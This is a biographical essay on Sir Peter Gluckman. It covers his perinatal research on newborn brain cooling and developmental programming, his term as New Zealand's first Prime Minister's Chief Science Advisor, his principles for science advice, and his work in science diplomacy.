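# Peter Gluckman: from paediatric research to international science advice

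## Medical training and research on early development, 1949–2009

Sir Peter Gluckman (born in Auckland on 8 February 1949) is a New Zealand paediatrician and biomedical scientist who in 2009 became his country's first Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor. He held that office until 2018, and from October 2021 to October 2026 he was president of the International Science Council, a Paris-based body of academies, scientific unions and research councils. Science advisers give governments evidence to inform decisions that politicians make, and much of the job is explaining the limits of that evidence and how firm a finding is. Gluckman came to this work at 60, after a career spent mostly on perinatal research, the study of the period shortly before and after birth.

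### Training, posts and honours

Gluckman earned a medical degree at the University of Otago in 1971 and a master's degree in medical science at the University of Auckland in 1976. After further training at the University of California, San Francisco, he returned in 1980 on a fellowship from the Medical Research Council of New Zealand and started a group in perinatal physiology. The Royal Society of New Zealand elected him a fellow in 1986. In 1988 he became professor of paediatric and perinatal biology at Auckland, where he also headed the paediatrics department. Biographies date his Doctor of Science degree to either 1987 or 1989.

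He was dean of medicine from 1992 to 2001, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Peter Gluckman*, and ran a research centre on developmental medicine at the same time. In 2001 he became founding director of the Liggins Institute, a University of Auckland centre for research on early life. It is named after Graham "Mont" Liggins, the New Zealand obstetrician who pioneered hormone injections in pregnancy to speed up the growth of premature babies' lungs. Gluckman also directed the National Research Centre for Growth and Development, a network of institutions that the government funded as a Centre of Research Excellence. Accounts date its start to 2002 or 2003, and it was renamed Gravida in November 2012, after he had left. He gave up both directorships in mid-2009 to become science adviser.

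The Royal Society of London elected Gluckman a fellow in 2001, the same year he received the Rutherford Medal, New Zealand's top science award. The American academy of medicine elected him in 2004 and the British one in 2006. The University of Auckland's *Professor Sir Peter Gluckman* lists his state honours as Companion of the New Zealand Order of Merit in 1997, Distinguished Companion in 2008 for services to medicine, and Knight in 2009. The knighthood replaced the 2008 award, a conversion he accepted after the government brought back titles.

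Gluckman has published more than 750 scientific papers, according to Oxford. Two lines of this research matter most for what came later, one because it helped to change hospital care and the other because it led him into public health.

### Cooling the newborn brain

A baby whose brain loses oxygen and blood flow around the time of birth can develop hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy, a brain injury that kills some infants and leaves others disabled. For a long time, doctors could resuscitate and support these babies but had no treatment for the injury itself.

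Brain cells deprived of oxygen run out of energy, and some die at once. When circulation returns, many of the remaining cells recover their energy supply and seem to function for some hours. Then the mitochondria, which supply the cells' energy, stop working properly, the tissue swells, seizures start, and cells go on dying for days. The delay leaves roughly six hours in which a treatment might still save neurons that survived the original injury. Cooling is a plausible candidate because it slows the brain's metabolism and dampens several of the processes that lead to the later deaths.

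Alistair Gunn, Gluckman and colleagues tested the idea in fetal sheep and published the result in 1997 as *Dramatic Neuronal Rescue with Prolonged Selective Head Cooling after Ischemia in Fetal Lambs*. They interrupted the blood supply to the brain for 30 minutes, waited 90 minutes, and then cooled the heads of nine fetuses for 72 hours with a coil around the skull. Seven others had the coil but no cooling. After five days the uncooled animals had lost 99% of the neurons in the parasagittal cortex, the strip on either side of the brain's midline, while the cooled animals had lost 40%. In further experiments by the group, cooling still gave some protection when it began 5.5 hours after the injury, before seizures, but none when it began at 8.5 hours, after seizures had started.

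Gluckman led the human trial, known as CoolCap, which was designed around those hours and published in *The Lancet* in 2005. It enrolled 234 newborns with moderate to severe encephalopathy. According to the 2023 review *Advances in Therapies to Treat Neonatal Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy*, 116 of them had selective head cooling, which began within 5.5 hours of birth and held the rectal temperature at 34–35 °C for 72 hours, while 118 had conventional care. The main outcome, death or severe disability at 18 months, was known for 218 children. It occurred in 59 of the 108 cooled infants (55%) and 73 of the 110 given conventional care (66%). The odds ratio was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.09, p = 0.10).

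A difference of 11 percentage points would matter a great deal to families if it were real, but 218 infants were too few to rule out chance by the usual standard. The investigators had also planned in advance to analyse infants separately by their brain activity before treatment. In the 172 with less severe abnormalities on a bedside recording, cooling cut the odds of a bad outcome by more than half (odds ratio 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.80). In the 46 with the most severe abnormalities, it had no apparent effect. This is biologically plausible, because a brain that has already lost most of its cells has few left to save. Still, a subgroup finding, even a planned one, is weak evidence for a new treatment when the trial's main result was not statistically significant.

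Other trials gave stronger evidence. In an American trial from the same year, doctors used blankets to cool the whole body to 33.5 °C. Death or disability occurred in 44% of cooled infants and 62% of the others, a statistically significant difference (risk ratio 0.72). In *A systematic review of cooling for neuroprotection in neonates*, Schulzke, Rao and Patole (2007) pooled five trials with 552 newborns and found a risk ratio of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92). On that estimate, doctors must cool about eight infants to spare one from death or disability, although the true number could be anywhere from five to 20. According to *The Vermont Oxford Neonatal Encephalopathy Registry*, the American regulator approved the head-cooling device on 20 December 2006, on condition that the maker offer hospitals a registry for following cooled infants.

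The later evidence is stronger for cooling in general than for the cap. Of the seven randomised trials that *Safety and efficacy of topiramate in neonates with hypoxic ischemic encephalopathy* counted in 2012, five cooled the whole body and only two the head. The benefit also does not extend to every hospital. Pauliah, Shankaran and colleagues (2013), in *Therapeutic Hypothermia for Neonatal Encephalopathy in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, combined seven trials with 567 infants and found no significant reduction in newborn deaths. Most of those infants had no invasive ventilation, and some of the hospitals cooled them with ice or water bottles, so poor equipment was a possible explanation. That explanation became less convincing in 2021, when the HELIX trial in India, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh used proper cooling devices in well-equipped units and found more deaths among cooled infants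 than among the others. The benefit of cooling for mild encephalopathy was still unsettled when Garegrat, Montaldo and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-body hypothermia in mild neonatal encephalopathy*, set out the protocol for a large trial.

### The predictive adaptive response

Gluckman's other main subject was the later health of babies who were not ill. Epidemiologists, above all David Barker in Southampton, had found that people who were small at birth had a higher risk of heart disease and type 2 diabetes decades later. Nicholas Hales and Barker proposed the "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis, which holds that poor growth in the womb impairs the pancreas and that the effects appear if the person later eats a rich diet. Such observations led to the field called developmental origins of health and disease, which studies how conditions before birth and in infancy affect later disease.

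Gluckman and the Southampton physiologist Mark Hanson proposed an evolutionary explanation in *Living with the Past*, published in *Science* in 2004. They refined it with the biologist Hamish Spencer in *Predictive adaptive responses and human evolution* (2005). Their explanation starts from developmental plasticity, the capacity of a single genotype to produce different bodies in different conditions. Some plastic responses help immediately. For example, a fetus that grows slowly when food is short is more likely to survive the shortage. Other responses, which the 2005 paper named predictive adaptive responses, need not help immediately and mainly improve fitness (survival and reproduction) later in life. Nutrients and hormones that cross the placenta provide cues about conditions outside the womb, and a fetus that receives few nutrients develops a body suited to scarcity.

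Rickard and Lummaa (2007), in *The Predictive Adaptive Response and metabolic syndrome*, list the traits that a body prepared for scarcity would have. Its tissues respond weakly to insulin, which reduces the energy that goes into growth and metabolism. It stores fat around the organs as a reserve and builds less muscle, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. The kidneys have fewer filtering units, and the stress response is stronger. These traits should help if food is scarce in adulthood. If food is plentiful, the combination of insulin resistance and a steady supply of sugar raises blood glucose and moves the person towards diabetes. Gluckman and Hanson call the difference between the predicted and actual environments "mismatch", and used the word as the title of a popular book in 2006.

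Two wartime famines seemed to support this idea. Adults whose mothers had starved during the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45 had impaired glucose tolerance, while those whose mothers had been through the siege of Leningrad did not. One explanation is that the prenatal forecast of scarcity was wrong for the Dutch, whose famine lasted months and was followed by plenty, but right in Leningrad, where food stayed short for years. The two populations also differed in much besides their later diet, which weakens this explanation.

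If early cues set the metabolism, a later cue might reset it. Mark Vickers, Gluckman and colleagues tested this idea in rats in *Neonatal Leptin Treatment Reverses Developmental Programming* (2005). Leptin is a hormone from fat tissue that signals to the brain how large the body's reserves are. They underfed pregnant rats, then gave the newborn daughters either leptin or salt water from day 3 to day 13. On a high-fat diet, the daughters given salt water became fat, inactive adults with high insulin. Those given leptin ate, moved and weighed about the same as the offspring of well-fed mothers.

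Later work narrowed this striking result. In *Thrifty metabolic programming in rats* (2014), Ellis, Morris and colleagues, including Vickers and Gluckman, reported that leptin rescued the female offspring of undernourished mothers but not the males. They also found that leptin after birth could itself induce the thrifty pattern when the mother had been well fed, which would be a serious hazard in any treatment for human infants. Timing is another obstacle, because leptin acts while the appetite circuits of the rat's brain are still forming, in the first weeks after birth, and much of the equivalent development in humans happens in the womb. The rat experiments show that an early metabolic setting can be changed, but they leave open whether evolution favoured that setting for its value in adulthood, which was the point critics disputed.

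### Can a fetus forecast adult life?

In *Environmental Quality, Developmental Plasticity and the Thrifty Phenotype*, Wells (2007) accepted that a vole fetus could forecast the conditions it would live in, but questioned whether a human fetus could. A vole lives a year or less, and before birth, melatonin from its mother signals the season. A human fetus would have to forecast conditions some two decades ahead, in a species whose ancestors moved around and exhausted their food supplies.

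Wells, a specialist in child nutrition, had a second, more fundamental objection: the mother's body shields the fetus from the conditions it is supposed to detect. Even extreme famine lowers average birth weight by no more than about half a kilogram, or 15%, and extra food in pregnancy raises it only slightly, even in seriously malnourished women. Birth weight reflects the mother's own growth and her nutrition before she conceived. On Wells's account, the fetus therefore receives information about its mother's past. This is still useful because human children depend on their parents for food for many years, and a child is better off if its needs match what its mother can supply. Disease follows when a rich diet in childhood upsets this match.

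Rickard and Lummaa proposed a way to test the competing claims, using people who were badly nourished both in the womb and afterwards. If Gluckman and Hanson are right, these people should survive and reproduce better than people whose nutrition improved or worsened after birth, because their bodies suit their circumstances. If early hunger merely does damage, they should do worst of all. Biologists call this second possibility the "silver spoon" model, in which a good start helps regardless of later conditions.

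Hayward, Rickard and Lummaa (2013) used Finnish church registers to test this prediction in *Influence of early-life nutrition on mortality and reproductive success*. They followed 1,643 males and 1,593 females, aged between 1 and 50, through the famine of 1866–68, when the death rate more than quadrupled. They used local rye and barley harvests to estimate how much food was available around each person's birth. People born in poor years fared worse during the famine, although they were predicted to be better prepared for it. From the lowest to the highest yields at birth, the chance of surviving rose by more than 8% for males and more than 10% for females. Married women born in good barley years were also more likely to have a child during the famine.

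Among males as a whole, the effect of rye was less than twice its standard error, and it was clear mainly among the poor. Among females, it appeared mostly in children. But one likely bias would have made the effect harder to detect. Frail people born in bad years would often have died before 1866, so those who lived to face the famine would have been hardier, yet they still did worse.

A companion study, Hayward and Lummaa's *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis* (2013), also covered ordinary years. It used records from four parishes between 1751 and 1877, including those of 4,251 children, and found no advantage for people whose early and later conditions matched. Children born around cold springs were most at risk in later cold springs, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers averaged conditions over three years around each birth, so they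 could not isolate a particular stage of pregnancy. They also could not examine survival in the first year of life. They concluded that they had no evidence for the hypothesis but could not definitively disprove it.

Hanson and Gluckman (2014), in *Early Developmental Conditioning of Later Health and Disease*, kept the hypothesis and answered the point about accuracy by arguing that a forecast need not be right more than half the time for natural selection to preserve it. The argument can be reconstructed with simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that scarcity before birth is followed by scarcity later, *B* the gain from being prepared for it, and *C* the loss from preparing for a scarcity that never arrives. Selection favours the response when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is four times *C*, selection favours the response when the forecast is right more than one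 time in five. *C* may have been small for most of human history, because diabetes and heart disease tend to develop after people have had their children.

This deals with accuracy, but the Finnish data also raise doubt about whether *B* is positive at all. If preparation brings no gain in a famine, the hypothesis fails whatever the value of *p*. But the critics' case also has a gap. Measuring *B* properly means comparing an undernourished fetus that adjusts with an equally undernourished one that does not, and parish registers contain no examples of the second. An adjustment could be the best course open to an undernourished fetus and still leave it worse off than a well-fed one.

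A more modest version of the idea, in which the forecast has to hold for months rather than decades, is probably more plausible. In populations without modern medicine, only about 60–75% of children live to reproductive age, so a trait that helps a small baby survive infancy could spread even if it did harm at 50. Hayward and colleagues cite malnourished Jamaican infants as consistent with this version. Evidence from other species also gives little support to long-range forecasting. The review *Developmental plasticity* reports that experiments on dozens of short-lived insects, amphibians, reptiles and plants favour silver-spoon explanations, with a few striking exceptions such as red squirrels.

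### From physiology to public health

Both sides accept that early nutrition affects later disease, and Gluckman based his public health work on that point. Hanson and Gluckman argued that if a tendency to obesity and insulin resistance is established early in life, programmes aimed at adults will probably come too late to achieve much. They also pointed out that the risk varies gradually across the whole normal range of birth sizes, so it concerns entire populations and not only very small babies.

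Asia was an obvious place to pursue this because, at a high body mass index, people of Chinese ancestry have about twice the risk of type 2 diabetes of people of European ancestry, and people of South Asian ancestry have about three times the risk. In 2007 Gluckman became programme director for growth, development and metabolism at the Singapore Institute for Clinical Sciences. He later became its chief scientific officer, the title listed in *Professor Sir Peter Gluckman*, a profile from the international research consortium EpiGen.

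The World Health Organization then set up a Commission on Ending Childhood Obesity in 2014, with Gluckman and the Pakistani physician Sania Nishtar as co-chairs. Cure Kids, a New Zealand charity that funds child health research, dates his role on the commission from 2014 to 2017. In its final report, published in January 2016, the commission asked governments to act on children's food and physical activity, care before and during pregnancy, diet in early childhood, health in schools, and treatment for children who were already obese. Its most contentious proposal was an effective tax on sugary drinks. It also recommended less marketing of unhealthy food to children and clearer nutrition labels.

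The advice on pregnancy draws most heavily on the research of the previous decade, and it is also the part for which the argument with Wells matters in practice. If birth weight mainly reflects how the mother grew up, extra food during pregnancy will do less than feeding girls well long before they conceive. The commission's call for care to begin before conception fits that view at least as well as it fits the forecasting hypothesis.

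## Chief Science Advisor to New Zealand's prime ministers, 2009–2018

John Key became prime minister in November 2008 after promising to appoint a science adviser. His National Party had set out the plan that year in a research policy, according to the Science Media Centre's *SMC Backgrounder*. When Key named Gluckman in May 2009, he said the post would give him a direct line to scientific advice, the public broadcaster RNZ reported. Gluckman started on 1 July and received a knighthood, unrelated to the appointment, on 1 August.

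### A committee of one

Formally, the adviser was a ministerial advisory committee with a single member. Gluckman (2011), in *Report to the Prime Minister on the Office of Chief Science Advisor*, admitted that this had confused people, many of whom expected a sizeable organisation. He had a chief of staff for the equivalent of four days a week and a strategic adviser for a day and a half. Funding came through the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), but the office stood outside the public service. Gluckman remained an employee of the University of Auckland, which seconded him to the government. This was meant to protect his independence, since an adviser with a university post to return to has less to fear from displeasing a minister.

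From the start, Gluckman's terms of reference allowed him to make public statements as well as give independent advice. He also worked under a "no surprises" policy, the New Zealand convention that ministers hear in advance about anything likely to cause controversy. After two years he told Key that nobody had interfered with the office's independence.

In the week of Gluckman's appointment, the government announced that food companies would not have to add folate to flour-based products. Gluckman had advised the government to require folate, which reduces neural-tube defects, serious malformations of the brain and spine. In his first media interview, a reporter asked how he felt about ministers ignoring him. As he recalled in an essay excerpted in the Science Media Centre's *Gluckman on science advice to government*, he replied that the evidence for folate was strong but that a democratic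 government could not easily ignore overwhelming public concern about food. He blamed medical scientists for failing to explain the case to the public.

Key renewed the appointment for two years in July 2011, according to NZCER's *Gluckman reappointed as Chief Science Advisor* (2011). DPMC also dates that term from July 2011 to June 2013, though some biographies give it as three years. A third term ran to June 2015 and a fourth to June 2018. Over those nine years Gluckman served Key, then Bill English of the National Party from December 2016, and then Jacinda Ardern of the Labour Party from October 2017. In June 2015 he received the Order of New Zealand, the country's highest civilian honour, which is limited to 20 living people.

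### How ministries used evidence

Some of the early work answered specific questions from Key, such as how to control the ingredients of methamphetamine. Key also asked for a study of why so many New Zealand teenagers had serious psychological and social problems, which grew into a taskforce and a long report in June 2011. Gluckman warned Key that the office could not take on another project that size without a separate budget. He thought a much shorter paper from April 2011, about how ministries used evidence, might turn out to be his most important contribution.

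In *Towards better use of evidence in policy formation*, Gluckman (2011) pointed to a weakness in the research that ministries buy. Other scientists usually review academic research twice, before it gets funding and again before publication. Much of the research that government agencies commission directly goes through neither check, so nobody can tell how reliable it is. Few experienced researchers join the public service, so few people there could judge it. Gluckman suspected that many government programmes would fail a proper test of effectiveness, and that some survived because voters or politicians believed they worked.

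Gluckman's cautionary example was Britain's handling of "mad cow disease". Officials at the agriculture ministry recognised the disease in 1986, at first concealed it, and avoided consulting scientific advisers. When they did seek outside advice, they constrained what the advisers could recommend, partly out of concern for the beef trade. The government took until 1996 to acknowledge that contaminated meat was almost certainly giving people a fatal brain disease, which killed about 170 people in the UK.

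Gluckman's office surveyed 17 public agencies in 2012 to find out how New Zealand's ministries compared. The head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked each agency to nominate a spokesperson, who received a questionnaire, consulted colleagues and gave a long recorded interview. Gluckman reported the results in *The role of evidence in policy formation and implementation* (2013), published by the Office of the Prime Minister's Science Advisory Committee.

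Practice varied widely. Some officials thought their main job was to carry out ministers' directions, and did not see offering a range of evidence-based options as their role. Others seemed to prefer their own beliefs or experience to research. Many agencies had rules for buying research but none for judging scientific advice, and several admitted that they did not routinely check whether a policy had worked. When asked about long-term planning, many officials described the next three years, and almost none looked 20 years ahead.

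Some agencies also used evidence well. Pharmac, the agency that decides which medicines the state will fund, reviewed evidence rigorously and had kept public support for some very unpopular decisions. Fisheries officials had a detailed protocol for scientific advice, but their ministry had relied too heavily on a passing comment in one academic paper when it dealt with Psa, a bacterial disease of kiwifruit.

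The survey probably gives a fair picture of how uneven practice was, but it is weaker evidence for Gluckman's remedy. One nominated official answered for each agency, and the report gives few counts, so readers cannot tell how common each failing was. The people asking the questions also worked for Gluckman, who had praised Britain's departmental science advisers the year before. Many agencies said such an adviser would not be relevant to their work. The report treats this as confirmation that officials did not yet understand the role, but some of them may have been right about their own agency.

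### Advisers inside departments

In 2013 Gluckman made five recommendations and singled out two as cheap and likely to make a real difference. These were to set common rules for obtaining scientific advice and to place a science adviser in each major ministry or cluster of ministries.

A departmental adviser would be an experienced researcher, but would not need to be an expert on every question. The adviser would need to know whom to ask, judge the quality of the answer and put it in a form policy staff could use. The adviser would also check commissioned research, train analysts and insist on proper evaluation of new programmes. Britain required every department to have such an adviser. New Zealand had too few scientists and too small a public service to copy that, so Gluckman proposed that related ministries share advisers, and estimated that four to six full-time positions would be enough.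 The primary industries ministry had already appointed an independent adviser in 2012.

The network grew quickly after that. In *Annual report 2014*, Gluckman (2015) told Key that advisers were now in place in key agencies. There were nine when the government changed in 2017, and all reported a smooth transition, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor's *Annual report 2016–17* (2017). The network survived the change of ruling party, although a new government could easily have treated it as a National Party project. Judging whether the nine advisers improved the use of evidence would require a second survey to compare with the one from 2012.

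The advisers also had less authority than their titles suggest. *Science Advice in New Zealand* (Jeffares, Boston and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semi-formal" network whose members mostly report to the head or deputy head of a ministry and only sometimes deal with ministers. Their joint forum depended on the goodwill of the ministries that sponsored it.

### The principles of 2014

Gluckman set out what he had learned in "The art of science advice to government", a March 2014 essay in *Nature* that gave ten principles for advisers. Curry (2014) reproduced several of them on a climate science blog.

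An adviser must first keep the trust of the public, politicians and other scientists at the same time. Ministers stop asking for advice if they expect the adviser to campaign against them, and the public stops listening to someone who seems to be the government's spokesperson. Scientists, who supply the evidence, will be slow to help an adviser who distorts it. An action that reassures one group may alarm another, as the folate interview could have done.

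He also told advisers to expect to inform policy, not make it. In the 2011 paper he had rejected the "technocratic" model, in which experts set the goals and politicians work out how to sell them. Elected governments also have to weigh cost, public opinion and values, and science cannot rank those. He accepted, for instance, that a country might have valid reasons to leave folate out of bread even if everyone agreed that it was safe and effective. He objected that officials had consulted the public without making the up-to-date science widely available.

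Science advisors need to state what is not known because governments ask questions that research can rarely answer definitively. Research on the climate or human behaviour usually narrows the range of plausible answers. Scientists can be tempted to claim more certainty than they have, and governments may then make bad choices. Gluckman had faced this problem after the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, when frightened residents wanted to know whether anyone could predict the next one.

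The best known of the principles is that an adviser should be a knowledge broker who explains the evidence and the options without promoting any one option. Gluckman took the idea from *The Honest Broker* (2007) by the American political scientist Roger Pielke. Gluckman's reason was that once people suspect an adviser of choosing evidence to suit a cause, they discount both the evidence and the cause.

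One official in the 2012 survey doubted that anyone could do this. The official said that people who care about a subject let their views affect which evidence they pick, which framework they use to analyse it and how much weight they give each option. Gluckman largely agreed that scientists have biases. He relied on procedures to limit them, such as peer review, declarations of conflicts of interest and a clear separation between assessing evidence and choosing a policy. These procedures reduce bias but don't eliminate it, because somebody still has to decide which questions to review.

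Two further principles are that advice should reach the head of government or of the department directly and uncensored, and that the adviser's role should be safe from political interference. The British beef scandal shows why they matter, because officials filtered the science before ministers or the public could use it.

### Methamphetamine residue in houses

In May 2018, during his last weeks in office, Gluckman published *Methamphetamine contamination in residential properties*, written with Anne Bardsley and Felicia Low. People who smoke or manufacture methamphetamine leave traces on walls and floors, and landlords had come to treat very small traces as a danger to the next tenant.

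From 2010, New Zealand's threshold for cleaning a house was 0.5 micrograms of methamphetamine per 100 square centimetres. In November 2016, the drafters of a new national standard were considering that level for houses where someone had made the drug and 1.5 micrograms for houses where someone had only smoked it, according to *Assessment of contamination levels in methamphetamine-tested properties in New Zealand*. The final standard of 2017 used 1.5 micrograms. Under these strict limits, landlords ended tenancies and claimed money from tenants, many of them vulnerable, and public housing stood empty.

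Gluckman concluded that the limits were far too low for screening every house, and that residue at those levels posed no health risk that required cleaning. He recommended screening at 15 micrograms, which was ten times the 2017 limit and 30 times the 2010 limit. The NZ Drug Foundation's *In the wake of the meth testing scam* went further, telling homeowners that no medical literature anywhere showed harm from third-hand exposure, meaning contact with residue left by someone else.

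That is less reassuring than it sounds, because few researchers had studied the question. Wright, Symons and colleagues (2020), in *Current practices underestimate environmental exposures to methamphetamine*, pointed out that methamphetamine also moves from surfaces into the air. The available guidelines for homes accounted for what people absorb by touching surfaces but not for what they breathe in, so they underestimated the total dose. This is a reasonable objection to treating any surface limit as exact, but it does not show that people in houses below 15 micrograms fall ill.

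The government later commissioned a review from ESR, a state research institute. ESR (2022) compared likely exposure with the reference dose, the amount a person could take in daily over a lifetime without appreciable risk, and found 15 micrograms also appropriate as a target for cleaning. The evidence therefore supports Gluckman's number better than it supports a claim of no harm at all. The case for changing the policy was even stronger, because the policy did certain harm by putting people out of their homes to prevent a hypothetical harm from faint residue.

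The government quickly directed Housing New Zealand, the state landlord, to compensate around 800 people for wrongful treatment, as reported in The Spinoff's *‘I literally covered my wall in Post-it notes’* (2018). The report helped those tenants more than years of general argument about evidence in government had. The timing was also politically easy, because most of the evictions had happened under National and Labour was now in power.

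### Youth offending and boot camps

On 12 June 2018 Gluckman released *It's never too early, never too late*, a discussion paper on preventing youth crime. The paper states that boot camps, which put young offenders through military-style discipline, do not work. It also states that "scared straight" programmes, which take young people to meet adult prisoners in the hope of frightening them, increase crime. A teenager who goes on such a visit can become more likely to offend than if nobody had stepped in.

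Both programmes rely on deterrence, and Gluckman cited evidence that the threat of harsh punishment or a long sentence has little effect on young people. He favoured supporting children and families much earlier, before offending becomes a habit, but argued that help could still make a difference in the teenage years. This continued his 2011 work on adolescence and resembled his medical argument that intervention in adulthood often comes too late.

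The dispute returned in November 2022, when Christopher Luxon, then leader of the opposition National Party, proposed military academies for young offenders. Gluckman, who no longer held any office that limited what he could say, publicly criticised the plan. He pointed out that the previous National government, which had appointed him, had tried boot camps without success. He called instead for early intervention, targeted mental health services, and services designed for Māori and Pasifika communities.

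Luxon became prime minister in November 2023 and went ahead. A pilot opened in Palmerston North in July 2024 with ten teenagers, who were to spend three months in a residence and nine months under supervision in the community. The long period of support afterwards makes the pilot more than a traditional boot camp, so the older research does not settle whether it could work, and ten participants are too few to settle it. By Gluckman's principles, the government was entitled to reject his advice but owed the public a clear account of the evidence against the idea.

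### Private adviser and public voice

The most sustained criticism of the office came from Shaun Hendy, a physicist at the University of Auckland, in his book *Silencing Science* (2016). Hendy started from a late 2014 survey in which the New Zealand Association of Scientists asked researchers whether their managers' policy, or fear of losing funding, had ever stopped them from commenting publicly on a controversial issue. More than 150 said yes within a few days, according to Scoop's *Silencing Science*. Because scientists chose whether to answer, the figure shows that the problem existed but not how common it was.

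If working scientists keep quiet, the public depends more on the chief adviser, but Hendy thought one person could not serve both the prime minister and the public. McLeod's *Are NZ's scientists scared to speak up?* quotes Hendy as writing that the prime minister had a science adviser and it was time for the public to have one. In an interview in the NZ Herald's *This is a really sad state of affairs*, Hendy said Gluckman's role left a gap and proposed a new parliamentary body to represent science.

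The objection holds whatever Gluckman's character. Good science depends on other people being able to check the work. But an adviser who is useful in private has to keep confidences, and outsiders cannot see which subjects the adviser has avoided in public to protect the relationship with the prime minister.

Gluckman's answer has to come mainly from what he wrote before the book appeared. He relied on the safeguards around the post: his university job, direct access to the prime minister and freedom to publish reports that did not reflect government policy. In *Annual report 2013-2014*, Gluckman (2014) thanked Key for respecting the role's independence and said people across political lines had noticed it. He also saw the public role more narrowly than Hendy did. In his view, a broker explains the evidence to everyone, including the prime minister, and leaves campaigning to others, so the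 private and public messages should be the same.

This is a good answer when the adviser speaks. In the folate interview, for example, Gluckman stated the evidence plainly even though it went against the government's decision. The answer is weaker when the adviser stays silent, because the public can't learn what went unsaid from a "no surprises" rule or from an adviser's own assurance of independence. In the folate case he also blamed scientists, which was fair but was also the most comfortable explanation for the politicians he had just begun to work for.

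Hendy later took up the problem in *Science Advice in New Zealand*, which he wrote with Jeffares, two others and Gluckman's successor, the biochemist Juliet Gerrard. The paper argues that early, informal advice has to be confidential, because an adviser who can drop in on a minister may stop a bad idea before anyone has spent money on it. It describes secondment as a real protection, since an academic who plans to return to research needs the respect of other scientists. For public scrutiny, it suggests a larger role for the Royal Society Te Apārangi, the national academy, and also raises Hendy's idea of an independent commissioner for science. Dividing the work this way seems better than asking one adviser to do all of it.

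### The office after Gluckman

In 2017, Gluckman told both main parties that he would leave when his term ended on 30 June 2018, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor's *Sir Peter Gluckman congratulates Professor Juliet Gerrard on her appointment* (2018). Gerrard, also on secondment from the University of Auckland, took over in July. Later that year she formalised the departmental advisers' meetings as the Chief Science Advisor Forum, with terms of reference.

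Her second term ended on 30 June 2024. Emails released by DPMC (2024) show that officials were discussing changes to the adviser's terms of reference that April, but the post stayed empty for about ten months after her term ended. In May 2025, Luxon's government appointed John Roche, an agricultural scientist who had been chief science adviser at the primary industries ministry.

Roche holds the same title, but he is a public servant based in DPMC and also deputy chair of a new council that advises the prime minister on science, innovation and technology. In 1News' *PM's new chief science advisor on role changes* (2025), Roche said that his advice was as frank as his predecessors' and "independent of thought", but also "considerate of the drivers of the day". His main task was the government's reform of the science system. The job did not yet include the kind of broad reports on public controversies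 that Gluckman and Gerrard had produced.

Under the new arrangement, the adviser no longer has a career outside government, the protection that Gluckman and his successor's co-authors valued most. The adviser is also closer to decisions about research funding. Jeffares and colleagues had wanted the adviser kept away from those decisions, although their worry was about academics with an interest in the money. Gluckman welcomed Roche's appointment and joined the new council, according to MBIE's *Members appointed to the PM’s Science, Innovation and Technology Advisory Council*.

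## Building INGSA and Koi Tū, and reviewing New Zealand science, 2010–2026

While advising prime ministers, Gluckman was also science envoy for New Zealand's foreign ministry. Some biographies date the role from 2010, while the OECD's *Peter Gluckman* gives 2012 to 2018. The work had begun by September 2010, when Gluckman announced in *Sir Peter Gluckman’s report on first year* that he and the ministry's chief executive, John Allen, would chair a committee to coordinate the country's scientific relationships overseas.

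### Science diplomacy for a small country

Science diplomacy is the use of scientific cooperation in foreign relations, and of diplomacy to make scientific cooperation possible. It matters to New Zealand because the country relies heavily on food exports, and many trade disputes depend on scientific questions, such as whether a shipment of fruit could carry a pest. *How a Small Country Can Use Science Diplomacy* (Gluckman, 2012), written with Stephen Goldson and Alan Beedle, describes how New Zealand abolished its own farm subsidies and pressed other countries to lower their trade barriers. New Zealand does better when disputes are settled by evidence rather than market size.

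The first network Gluckman helped to set up was for chief science advisers from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. In 2012 New Zealand and Russia proposed a meeting of the advisers, and APEC's leaders approved it. Gluckman and an Indonesian deputy minister, Agus Hoetman, chaired the first meeting in Medan in June 2013, according to the Office of the Prime Minister’s Science Advisory Committee's *Meeting of APEC Chief Science Advisors in Indonesia* (2013). Sixteen economies sent advisers to the second, in Auckland in 2014. Gluckman told Mike Ives, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, that the group had no authority to be more than a "talking shop", though he thought it an important one.

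The Small Advanced Economies Initiative had fewer members and a wider agenda. Key announced it in August 2012, with Denmark, Finland, Israel, Singapore and New Zealand as the first participants, each with four to eight million people. The New Zealand Government's *NZ to host small advanced economies meeting* (2012) says that each would send senior people from science and innovation as well as foreign and trade policy, and that Gluckman would lead the project jointly with two ministries. By 2017 it had seven members and Gluckman's Auckland office was running it, according to Kiwiblog's *A G7 for small countries* (2017). Officials exchanged ideas on trade negotiations, digital skills and how a small country can deal with companies like Google and Apple. The post says the initiative had gained considerable credibility around the world, but its examples are all of such exchanges, and it names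 no policy that a member adopted as a result.

In October 2016 Gluckman chaired the first global workshop of science advisers to foreign ministries, at an international research institute near Vienna (IIASA, 2017). That year New Zealand, the United States, Britain and Japan formed a permanent network of such advisers, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) gave Gluckman its science diplomacy award.

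He and three people who had advised the American, British and Japanese foreign ministries then wrote an account of science diplomacy for officials. Diplomats had been using a classification from a 2009 meeting of the AAAS and the Royal Society that distinguished science that informs foreign policy, diplomacy that helps scientists cooperate, and scientific cooperation that improves relations between countries. Gluckman, Turekian and colleagues (2017) objected in *Science Diplomacy* that a single project often does all three. International work on climate change, for example, needed diplomats to set up the scientific assessments, scientists from many countries to carry them out, and measurements to check whether governments keep their promises. The classification is therefore little help to a ministry deciding whether to fund such a project.

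They proposed asking whose interest an activity serves. New Zealand served a national interest when it invested in a synchrotron (a source of very bright X-rays for research) in Australia, because its scientists and companies needed one and the country could not justify building its own. Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have a shared interest in mountain gorillas, which live across their borders and attract tourists who bring in money, so they use shared scientific plans to protect them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 serves a global interest by suspending governments' territorial claims and setting the continent aside for research.

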